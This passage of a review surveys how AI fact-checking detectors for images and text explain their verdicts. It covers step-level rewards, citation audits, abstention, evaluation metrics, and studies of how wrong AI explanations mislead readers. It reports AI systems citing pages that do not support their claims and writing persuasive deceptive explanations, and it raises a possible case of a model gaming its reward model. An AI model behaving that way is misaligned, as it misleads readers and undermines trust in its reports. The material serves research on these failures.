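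#### Scoring each step

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured how rewarding correct answers affects a model's reasoning, using text-only questions about a supplied passage. A language model checked whether the passage supported each sentence of the reasoning. As one 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained using GRPO with this reward, its final answers became better supported, but the share of responses with fully supported reasoning fell.

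Nie and colleagues also tested whether false steps matter when the answer is right. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the unsupported steps, and two small models gave unsupported answers to 59% and 49% of them. Those rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time. Still, it is fair to conclude that a false step can cause errors elsewhere.

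FaithRL scores each sentence of the model's reasoning. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If the answer is right, a sentence gets +1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it does not, so a correct answer no longer keeps false steps from being penalized.

FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there. If the original answer gets a reward of $R$ and the new one $R'$, the shared beginning effectively gets $(R + R')/2$. The abandoned ending gets an extra $-(R' - R)/2$ and the new ending an extra $(R' - R)/2$. With $R = -1$ and $R' = 1$, the beginning gets 0, the old ending −1 and the new ending +1, so only the part after the cut is penalized.

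When steps are scored, a model can earn points with true sentences that add nothing, so Nie and colleagues penalised sentences that kept repeating an earlier one. After training, the share of unsupported sentences in correctly answered questions fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B was also more accurate with FaithRL, averaging 73.7 on five sets of questions, compared with 69.9 with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO cut the share of the model's answers that the passage supported from 90.1% to 81.8%, while FaithRL raised it slightly to 91.5%.

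Some misinformation detectors are already trained on more than the label. When an investigation fails, EviScene's training corrects it at the earliest wrong decision, much as FaithRL restarts from the first unsupported sentence.

MIC's reward also scores its description and explanation, but only by how close they are in meaning to reference texts. "A German flag above the crowd" and "a Belgian flag above the crowd" are probably close by that measure, which may be one reason MIC still names wrong countries after training. The reward also ignores the reasoning trace, the only text that can influence MIC's verdict. Scoring that trace sentence by sentence would require a checker that can reliably tell whether a statement is true of a picture, and the one Jin and colleagues built still misses or wrongly locates many errors.

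## Real sources that do not support the verdict

A detector that searches the web can copy the date of the Atami mudslide from a 2021 news report instead of generating it from memory, and a reader can follow the link to check. Search therefore reduces invented facts. But a real page may still not support the verdict, and a reader may find this harder to notice than an invented shop sign because the link works and the page looks relevant.

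Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Post*, measured how much accuracy depends on having the right evidence. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether social media posts with images, all reviewed by the fact-checking site Snopes, were true, false or unproven. It classified 30.6% of 1,268 posts correctly from their text alone, and 84.5% when it also had the evidence from Snopes's articles. AgentFact, the team's own system, uses the same model but has to find evidence on the web, without fact-checking sites, and it classified 57.8% correctly. A language model had extracted the supplied evidence from articles that contained the verdict, so some of it may have revealed the answer. Still, the 27-point gap suggests that a lot goes wrong when a system finds and chooses its own pages.

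### The right subject but the wrong picture

Suppose a detector searches for the caption of the flood post and finds a report of a flood at the same border in an earlier year. It could overlook the date, take the report as confirmation and judge the post true. Or it could notice the date and conclude that the photograph comes from the earlier flood. It would then reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, because the photograph shows Atami.

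*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) illustrates the problem using an aerial photograph of a flood in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018 and a made-up caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A news report about a flood in City A is on topic, but nothing in it connects the photograph to the city. The photograph's archive record gives the place and date, and so refutes the caption.

AgentFact correctly answered "false" when it checked a photograph that supposedly showed 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution, but the sources it cited covered related topics, not the photograph. They were a Getty Images search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and a Human Rights Watch page about China's anti-corruption campaign. Snopes had found the original Getty caption, which identifies a 2004 sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou. An accuracy score counts AgentFact's answer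 as a success, but a fact-checker couldn't publish it with that evidence.

### Qualifications lost in a summary

The Quint's fact-checkers concluded that the second clip in the Nepal video *probably* showed Tyrnyauz. DEFAME, like many detectors, reasons from short summaries of the pages it finds. If a summary leaves out "probably", the later steps have no record of the doubt, and the explanation presents the tentative location as fact.

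Chatbots make similar omissions in text-only tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions. Several chatbots gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions.

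Agents in a multi-agent system can pass such errors to one another. In one text-only case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a research agent took figures from several documents but cited only an OECD report, which did not support them. The agent that wrote the final answer copied the figures and the citation. Its sentence matched the research agent's note, so only checking the OECD report would have exposed the mistake.

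### Citations that do not contain the statement

An explanation might correctly state that the flood photograph was taken in Atami on 3 July 2021 but link to a report about the mudslide that doesn't include the photograph, so the link would not prove the statement.

There is little data on how often this happens with images. Xu and colleagues had three people rate explanations for 40 posts on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no errors. AgentFact scored 0.95 for using its evidence properly, and LEMMA, an earlier system with search, scored 0.80. For whether the explanation justified the verdict, AgentFact scored 0.76 and LEMMA 0.43. AgentFact seems to have seldom invented or misused a source, but what it found often didn't justify its conclusion, as with EviScene's agent. These are average ratings, so they don't show what share of citations were faulty.

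The larger audits all cover text only. Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* describes a 2025 study in which Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) includes an audit of three models' answers to biomedical questions, which checked whether the cited papers supported the statements beside them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, summarises an audit of individual claims in AI search answers.

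| Text-only audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, in Government Technology | 1,600 queries | about 60% answered wrongly (Perplexity 37%, ChatGPT Search 67%) |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real papers | 37.4% supported the statement, 46.7% partly, 15.9% not at all |
| Audit in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* | 98,020 claims | about 11% insufficiently supported |

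These rates measure different things. The Tow Center asked tools to trace a quotation to its source, which is harder than citing a page one has just read, and the tools it tested are now more than a year old. The biomedical audit is closer to what a detector does. Nearly all the citations in it led to a real paper, so checking that links work would have caught few of the faults. Citations that partly supported their claims were three times as common as citations that gave no support. The Atami report without the photograph would probably count as partial support, because it supports the date and place of the mudslide but not the claim about the picture. Citations in explanations about images may well do worse than those in these text-only studies, because they often have to establish both what happened and that the picture shows it.

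### An empty search taken as proof

If a detector searches for a resident's own photograph of the Nepal flood, finds nothing and answers "false", the empty result does not support that verdict, because the search engine may not have indexed the photograph.

AgentFact reached a verdict that its sources did not support when it checked an authentic photograph of Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together at Live Aid in 1985. It established that all three had appeared there, found no report of a joint performance and answered "false". Its prompts had told the model that absence of evidence doesn't imply falsity, and to answer "unproven" when the evidence was insufficient.

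How much an empty search should count depends on how often the search succeeds for true posts of the same kind. If it finds support for a share $a$ of true posts and a share $b$ of false ones, an empty result multiplies the odds that the post is false by

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $b$ is 0.05. For photographs from news agencies, $a$ might be 0.95, so an empty search multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which is strong evidence. For residents' photographs, $a$ might be 0.10, so the factor is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and an empty search provides almost no evidence.

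Chatbots can also reject true breaking news, as GPT-4o did when it judged the claim about Robert Fico without search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a text-only test in which a chatbot, asked about the United States' capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, replied, "That didn't happen."

Researchers who audit citations can make the same mistake. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing. A re-examination found errors in the audit and traced every one of those citations to an entry in the papers' source files. The new version never counts an unanswered query as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

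### Unreliable pages

A website that copies the Atami photograph with its Nepal caption seems to confirm the post, and each additional copy looks like further confirmation. Ni's detector, SAFE-MR, therefore counts near-identical reports as one source.

The pages that AI tools cite are often of doubtful quality, at least in text-only studies. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a study in which 71.4% to 86.3% of an assistant's sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), researchers asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector of AI-written text classed about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The detector makes mistakes, and AI-generated pages aren't necessarily false, but a search that finds one may return a hallucination with a real link.

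Tools that search the same web can handle false claims quite differently. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a text-only test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

According to Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos*, Full Fact found several cases in which Google's AI tools repeated false claims about miscaptioned footage that the charity had already debunked. People can also plant pages to mislead a detector.

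### What public cases can show

On 24 September 2026, President Trump hosted a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and a picture soon circulated in which Elon Musk appeared to balance cutlery on his finger there. Someone had altered a Getty Images photograph with AI. *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo, reports how four chatbots assessed the picture. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own company, called it real and repeated this when asked whether it was sure. ChatGPT and Gemini identified it as fake, and Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that looked fused. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence either way.

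Grok's reason was that the people, clothing, room and moment matched the documented event. Most of that was true, because the dinner took place and the altered picture was made from a real photograph of it, but none of it shows that Musk was holding cutlery.

This case would be a poor basis for ranking the four chatbots. Ten days earlier, Gizmodo's *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem* (Novak, 2026) described an AI-made picture of Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course. Claude listed signs that it was a real photograph, including consistent lighting and anatomically correct hands, and ChatGPT and Copilot answered similarly. Gemini found none of Google's watermarks but flagged the picture as possibly AI-generated. However, in an earlier case that NDTV's *When AI Tries to Identify AI* takes from the news agency AFP, Gemini and Copilot both called a picture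 of a protest genuine, although Google's own Gemini model had generated it.

A single case shows that a failure can happen and what reasons the chatbot gives for it, but it is almost no evidence of how often such failures happen. Suppose one chatbot is right about 90% of such pictures and another about 60%, and that their errors are independent. On a single picture, the better chatbot would be right and the other wrong only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4). They would tie 58% of the time, and the weaker one would look better 6% of the time. Reporters also tend to write about striking failures, so published cases probably make chatbots look worse than they are.

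Systematic tests are more informative. In 2025, the Tow Center gave seven chatbots news photographs and asked whether each was real and where, when and by whom it was taken. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers had the location, date and photographer all correct. This standard is strict, because a fact-checker can refute the flood caption without the photographer's name. The chatbots were also older models.

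Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots in August on fake content and false claims then circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. The failures after publication are more informative because reliable evidence was online by then, so those chatbots either didn't look for it, didn't find it or didn't use it properly.

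### Reading the page and comparing the pictures

A detector should open a page before citing it, because a title or search extract may omit the date or the qualification that matters. EviScene's agent gave sufficient grounds less often when it could not open pages or compare pictures. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites an audit in which 27.1% of the links in AI search answers were inaccessible, removed or not text.

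For images, the detector must also establish that the page shows the same picture. Wang and colleagues instructed EviScene to treat a reverse image search only as evidence that pictures match, and to use other sources for the place and date. AgentFact sorts the pictures it finds into near-copies, other pictures of the same event, and unrelated pictures, which it discards. Removing the image module from an earlier version of AgentFact lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 53.4%.

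A near-copy published before the Nepal flood would show that the photograph in the flood post is not of that flood. A near-copy from August 2026 wouldn't prove that the photograph was new, because the search may have missed an earlier one. Ni notes that dates on old pages can also be missing or wrong. In the Grok case, the original photograph was available from Getty, and comparing it with the altered version would have revealed the change to Musk's hand.

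The comparison depends on how well the model interprets images, though. When Xu and colleagues gave models the post's picture as well as the evidence from Snopes, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.5% to 83.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 44.0% to 40.8% for the open model Qwen2-VL.

### Checking each cited sentence

An entailment check tests whether a passage, if true, makes the sentence that cites it true. A second model usually does the checking. A sentence about an image often has to be split into separate claims first. For example, "The photograph shows the Atami mudslide of July 2021" requires evidence that the mudslide happened and a source that contains the photograph and links it to the event. One source may do both, but a report about the mudslide alone supports only the first claim.

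Models used to check whether a source supports a statement disagree about what counts as support. In the biomedical audit, one judge model found that 15.9% of the citations did not support their statements at all, while a second put it at 10.6%. The check also has to use the original page, because the OECD figures would have passed a comparison with the agent's note. Even then, it can't detect that the page itself is false, so a website that says the Atami photograph was taken in Nepal would fully support the sentence "the photograph shows Nepal".

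Some checks don't need a model. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, describes a text-only system for explaining credit card recommendations. The recommendations come from a conventional program, and a language model writes the explanation and lists the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. Software then applies four tests:

1. The cited piece of evidence exists.
2. The names are on the list of permitted names.
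3. Each number exactly matches one in the data.
4. The claim cites the right kind of evidence. For example, a comparison between cards has to cite a comparison.

A detector could use a similar fourth rule requiring any claim about where a photograph was taken to cite a page that contains the photograph. That rule would have excluded AgentFact's evidence about the supposed execution.

The tests rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, mostly because the claims cited the wrong kind of evidence. Returning the errors to the model for one correction raised the share that passed from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude. Some rejections were over trivial differences, such as 2400.0 in place of 2400.00. The tests also miss any statement that appears in the prose but not in the model's list. The method depends on having structured data.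 For web pages, a model would first have to extract the dates and places, and that model could also leave out a "probably".

### Answering "not enough information"

If the evidence settles nothing, the detector should be able to decline. SAFE-MR estimates two things separately: the probability $p$ of its preferred verdict, and the probability $s$ that the evidence is enough to justify a decision. It gives the verdict only if

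$$s \ge 0.52 \quad\text{and}\quad u = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \le 0.38$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty about the verdict, from 0 for certainty to 1 for even odds. The second condition requires $p$ to be at least about 93%. With only a general report of the Nepal flood, the model might be 95% sure that the post is true but put $s$ at 0.3, so it would abstain. During training, Ni removes decisive evidence from some examples and penalises the model unless $s$ falls by at least 0.2. Adding an irrelevant page is supposed to leave $s$ unchanged.

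Ni tested the detector on 600 posts with images, each under nine conditions, and made it answer every time. The table compares it with a similar model that had the same evidence but was not trained to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

| Evidence supplied | Similar model | SAFE-MR |
|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 80.5% | 84.6% |
| With irrelevant pages added | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| With misleading pages added | 69.8% | 78.2% |
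| With unresolved contradictions | 68.3% | 76.4% |
| With 75% of the key evidence removed | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| None | 63.5% | 64.3% |

Irrelevant pages, which contain nothing false, lowered the ordinary model's score by almost five points and SAFE-MR's by less than two. However, Ni created these faults artificially, and the detector may have learned to recognise their style.

When the detector could withhold its least secure 20% of verdicts, 8.5% of the rest were wrong, compared with 13.8% when a model withheld verdicts according to ordinary confidence. The size of that gain looks doubtful. Across all nine conditions, SAFE-MR was wrong about 22% of the time when it had to answer, so about three quarters of the withheld verdicts must have been wrong to leave an error rate of 8.5% on the rest. On a question with two answers, reversing the withheld verdicts would then have made most of them correct,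 which one would not expect of cases the model merely found uncertain. Ni suggests sending withheld posts to human reviewers with a list of what is missing, but has not tested whether this saves them time.

General-purpose models are poor at recognising when evidence is insufficient. GPT-4o-mini identified 49.3% of the unproven posts in RW-Post without evidence, but only 31.0% when given evidence from Snopes. The evidence seems to make the model more likely to give a definite verdict.

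The opposite error is also common. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced evidence through a text-only fact-checker built on Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters. In small collections where search was easy, the fact-checker wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that human annotators had settled. The model had all the annotators' evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these and reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules meant to block unsupported verdicts overturned those 18.

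One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found the sentence that refutes this, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because there was no supporting passage. Blocking the verdict was right, but it would have been better to return the contradiction to the model. On real-world claims from AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65%, one point below the score for answering "refuted" every time.

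Search was still a problem in larger collections. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the full ones, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Neither follow-up searches nor an agent that chose its own searches recovered the loss. An answer of "not enough information" can therefore mean that no evidence exists, that the search missed it, or that the model had it but did not use it. A fact-checker needs to see the pages the detector read to tell which.

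## How explanations are tested and what they do to readers

A fact-checker can open the pages a detector read and judge its explanation by hand. Researchers who compare detectors on thousands of posts need quicker tests, but each of the usual ones can pass a false explanation.

Suppose a fact-checker's reference explanation for the flood post is "The photograph shows a mudslide in Atami, Japan, in July 2021, not the flood in Nepal." Two detectors correctly answer "false". One gives a correct explanation, "This is the 2021 Atami landslide, so the caption gives the wrong place and date." The other names the wrong city in its explanation, "The photograph shows a mudslide in Kobe, Japan, in July 2021, not the flood in Nepal."

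### Similarity to a reference explanation

The simplest tests count shared words. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

The false Kobe explanation shares 15 of its 16 words with the reference and scores 30/32, or 0.94. The correct explanation shares only three words in order ("the", "Atami", "the") and scores 6/31, or 0.19. The false explanation scores almost five times as high because its wording is closer to the reference's.

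Braun and colleagues compared DEFAME's justifications with fact-checkers' rulings on MOCHEG. DEFAME scored 18.72 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. After they added one example ruling to the prompt, it scored 25.37, slightly more than models fine-tuned on such rulings. The example is very unlikely to have made DEFAME a better fact-checker, and Braun and colleagues attribute the increase to the metrics' sensitivity to wording. BERTScore compares words by meaning, but it barely distinguished the systems, all of which scored between 84 and 88.

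Embedding similarity is more forgiving of paraphrase. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the problem. In this example, the first two numbers represent what the reference and the Kobe explanation have in common (a photograph of a mudslide in Japan, not Nepal), and the third represents the city. The cosine between (5, 5, 1) and (5, 5, −1) is 49/51, or 0.96, even though the two texts differ on the city, which is the fact a reader would repeat.

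#### One model as both reward and measure

MIC, the detector for AI-edited details in news pictures, was trained partly with a reward for embedding similarity to reference texts. Zeng and colleagues used the same embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, for this reward and to measure the quality of MIC's explanations. Because MIC could have learned phrasing that scores well only with that model, they also scored the explanations with two other embedding models and with a language model, Qwen3-32B, as a judge. The table gives the explanation scores for pictures whose replacement elements also appear in training.

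| Measure | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (also the reward) | 17.88 | 25.24 | 82.54 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 15.73 | 23.42 | 74.70 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 19.44 | 30.89 | 82.67 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 20.74 | 22.84 | 85.29 |

MIC's lead is about as large on every measure, which is a good answer to the worry about relying on a single embedding model. MIC also still scored between 67 and 76 on unseen elements. These results don't settle whether the explanations are true, because all four measures compare MIC's text with references produced in the same way as the ones it trained on. The other models had never seen such references. They also often called an edited picture consistent, which left them with no explanation to score, so their low figures probably reflect both poor detection and poor explaining.

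The judge and the embedding model also ranked two weaker models' explanations in opposite orders. The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini on embedding similarity (29.11 against 17.88) but lower with the judge (9.87 against 20.74). I would trust neither ranking without reading some of the explanations.

### A language model as grader

A language model that receives the reference should distinguish Kobe from Atami, which makes it a better grader than either kind of similarity score. But its judgements can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

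*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pictures change how vision-language models interpret text. Thirteen models read 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" that can be literal or figurative, and chose one of four labels for how the sentence used the phrase. Each sentence came with no picture, a picture of the correct reading, or a picture of the opposite one. The instructions told the models to ignore the picture, so it should not have changed their labels.

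Adding a picture of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Keeping the picture but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%, so part of the effect is ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went in the direction of the misleading picture, so the labels did not drift towards what the picture showed. GPT-5.2 was among the models whose labels changed least, with changes of 10.0% and 9.1%.

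Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% with or without a picture, because the changes in individual labels cancelled out. This instability may therefore have little effect on a benchmark average but still make the grade for a single explanation unreliable. That matters when a grader's individual decisions are used in training, as when Gemini 3.7 Flash chose which corrected investigations EviScene would learn from. The labels required fine distinctions on which people also disagreed, so a grader would probably be more consistent on a clear question, such as whether two texts name the same city.

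#### Grading each step

A grader can also check every step of the reasoning against the documents the model read. Pham, Le and Luu built a test of how well graders do this, *GRACE* (2026), using text only. Ten models answered questions about supplied passages and wrote out their reasoning. Human annotators then marked each of 2,044 steps as supported by the passages or not. (They call supported steps "faithful", but this is a different property from whether the reasoning produced the answer.)

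Of the reasoning texts with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% ended in the right answer. Pham and colleagues chose texts on which language-model graders had disagreed, so the share may differ in ordinary use. Even so, a correct verdict is poor evidence that the explanation before it is sound.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best grader at finding unsupported steps, with an F1 of 81.5, compared with 78.5 for GPT-5.4 and 66.9 for GPT-5.4-mini. When the graders also had to name the type of error, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 72.1 and GPT-5.4 to 58.4. A list of error types in the prompt helped the graders find errors. Without it, the detection score of the open model Gemma-4-31B dropped from 77.5 to 68.8. One type on the list is attaching a fact to the wrong entity, which is roughly the error in the Kobe explanation. Training on 6,915 labelled examples raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model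 from 49.6 to 71.2.

### Taking the evidence away

None of these tests shows whether the detector used the evidence it cites. Researchers can check this by removing one piece of evidence and measuring how much the verdict's probability falls. Ai and colleagues propose the same comparison for a whole rationale. Suppose a detector gives "false" a probability of 0.95 with the 2021 report from Atami and 0.40 without it. The 0.55 drop means that the verdict depended on the report. The reverse test keeps only the cited evidence to see whether it is enough for the model to reach the same verdict.

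The Kobe explanation could pass both tests, just as the imaginary Japanese lettering met Ai and colleagues' conditions. The detector may have read the Atami report, based its verdict on it and then written the wrong city.

A difference of zero is also hard to interpret. If the search returned two copies of the Atami report, removing either one would leave the probability at 0.95, so each would look useless. The same happens if the model learned about the mudslide in training. Researchers can avoid the first problem by removing every page that contains the same fact, but that doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The verdict may also change simply because the shortened set of evidence is unlike anything in the training data.

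### People rating the reports

Braun and colleagues asked people with higher education to score fact-checking reports from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the report flows logically, without contradictions) and completeness (whether the evidence is enough to reach the verdict). The reports came from DEFAME and from GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step without search. The team collected 185 ratings on 36 claims from VERITE, MOCHEG and AVeriTeC, and reformatted GPT-4o's reports so that raters couldn't tell the systems apart by layout.

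DEFAME and GPT-4o did about equally well on coherence, but DEFAME did much better on completeness, with a p-value of about $9 \times 10^{-9}$. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because only 31 of the ratings were of GPT-4o's reports and the test treats ratings of the same claim as independent. The result was also nearly inevitable, since GPT-4o had no search tool and its reports could contain no sources. For a photograph of police and protesters at the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto, GPT-4o's report only argued that the scene fitted the event, while DEFAME's cited the Toronto Star.

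Braun and colleagues also take the ratings as a sign that DEFAME does not hallucinate much. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because neither question was about whether the statements were true. For example, one of DEFAME's wrong reports confirmed that a picture showed a military spouses' club at a luncheon on 24 April, and linked to an article about such a photograph. The article was real, but it contained a different photograph. A rater who didn't open the link would have had good reason to call the report complete.

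### What a wrong explanation does to a reader

Ratings measure what people think of an explanation, while other experiments measure whether it makes their beliefs more accurate. The best-known of these belief experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old.

#### Convincingly wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 people online, 16 for each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group saw only the claim. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, or both. The fifth group saw the claim with two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false.

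People got 59% of the claims right without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Checking a claim took about one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so readers would have done slightly better by copying them. These averages combine very different results for the claims GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong.

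| What readers saw | Readers' accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Readers' accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many found the wrong ones convincing because they quoted the passages. Readers who caught an error mostly noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make this clue rarer.

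The table implies a rough break-even point. If the model is right on a share $a$ of claims, explanations beat passages when

$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1-a)$$

which holds when $a$ is above about 0.70. In the VeriTaS results, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct verdict on 89.6% of recent claims with search and 62.2% without it. By this arithmetic its explanations would serve readers better than passages in the first case and worse in the second. The calculation assumes that readers would react to a new model's errors as they did to GPT-3.5's, and with 16 people per condition the percentages themselves are uncertain.

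#### Headlines with pictures

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed a representative sample of 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines with their pictures. Half of the headlines were true. One group reported whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, people saw no fact-check, a human fact-check, a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) fact-check, or a button to reveal the ChatGPT fact-check.

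The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 35% of the false ones has a discernment of 25 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, and the optional version barely changed it.

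ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, called four false and expressed uncertainty about 13. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points. Human fact-checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom confirmed. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers told people when ChatGPT had written a fact-check but not who had written the human ones, and some people may have distrusted ChatGPT.

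#### Explanations for the wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding an explanation to a wrong label misleads people more than the label alone. They had 589 people rate 20 headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system and then revise their ratings. About half saw only a label. The rest also saw a reason, which GPT-3 had written by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". Half of the feedback was wrong.

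A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a wrong explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrong labels also lowered belief in true headlines, and adding an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72 points. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. The effect was weaker when the reason given did not support the label, with belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower.

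Wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than correct ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false content may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that correct feedback often confirmed what people already believed, so their ratings had less room to change. The researchers also chose the most suitable of several generated explanations, and half the explanations were wrong, a higher error rate than any useful detector would have. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm a persuasive error can do than of the harm a detector would do overall.

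An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), included trivia as well as headlines. One of its printed examples treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This error does not affect the results for headlines.

### Newer experiments, and experiments with pictures

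Image labels can mislead people about posts that carry no label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people judged claims with pictures, some of them labelled as AI-generated. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures. The Atami photograph is authentic, so it would get no label, and people on a platform that labels AI pictures might be more likely to believe its false caption.

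People also reject real pictures. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 people discussed pairs of headlines and pictures with an AI system for three rounds each. Many at first thought a real photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's was fabricated. An explanation that only lists grounds for suspicion does not help such a reader. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the dialogues lowered belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at telling true from false, so conversation may not teach people to judge claims on their own.

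Some detectors produce several rationales per post, and readers may see them disagree. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested explanations based on a post's content, its social context, or both, in one experiment about COVID-19 and another about politics. Explanations generally helped people detect misinformation, but how much depended on whether the content and social explanations agreed. MMRGV, which writes three rationales and can overrule them, would often produce the less helpful combination.

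In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts claims with an AI system's verdict and its stated certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some saw neither. The researchers varied whether the verdict was right and whether the certainty was high or low. Participants relied on evidence in every condition, but they used it less often when they had an explanation and went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

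Together with the results of Si and colleagues, this suggests that explanations help most when the verdict is right and the source is easy to check, and that fluent explanations make people less likely to check. The danger is a wrong explanation with no obvious flaw, because nothing in it prompts the reader to check the source. The Kobe explanation has this problem, although the reader would still get the right verdict.

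### Remedies

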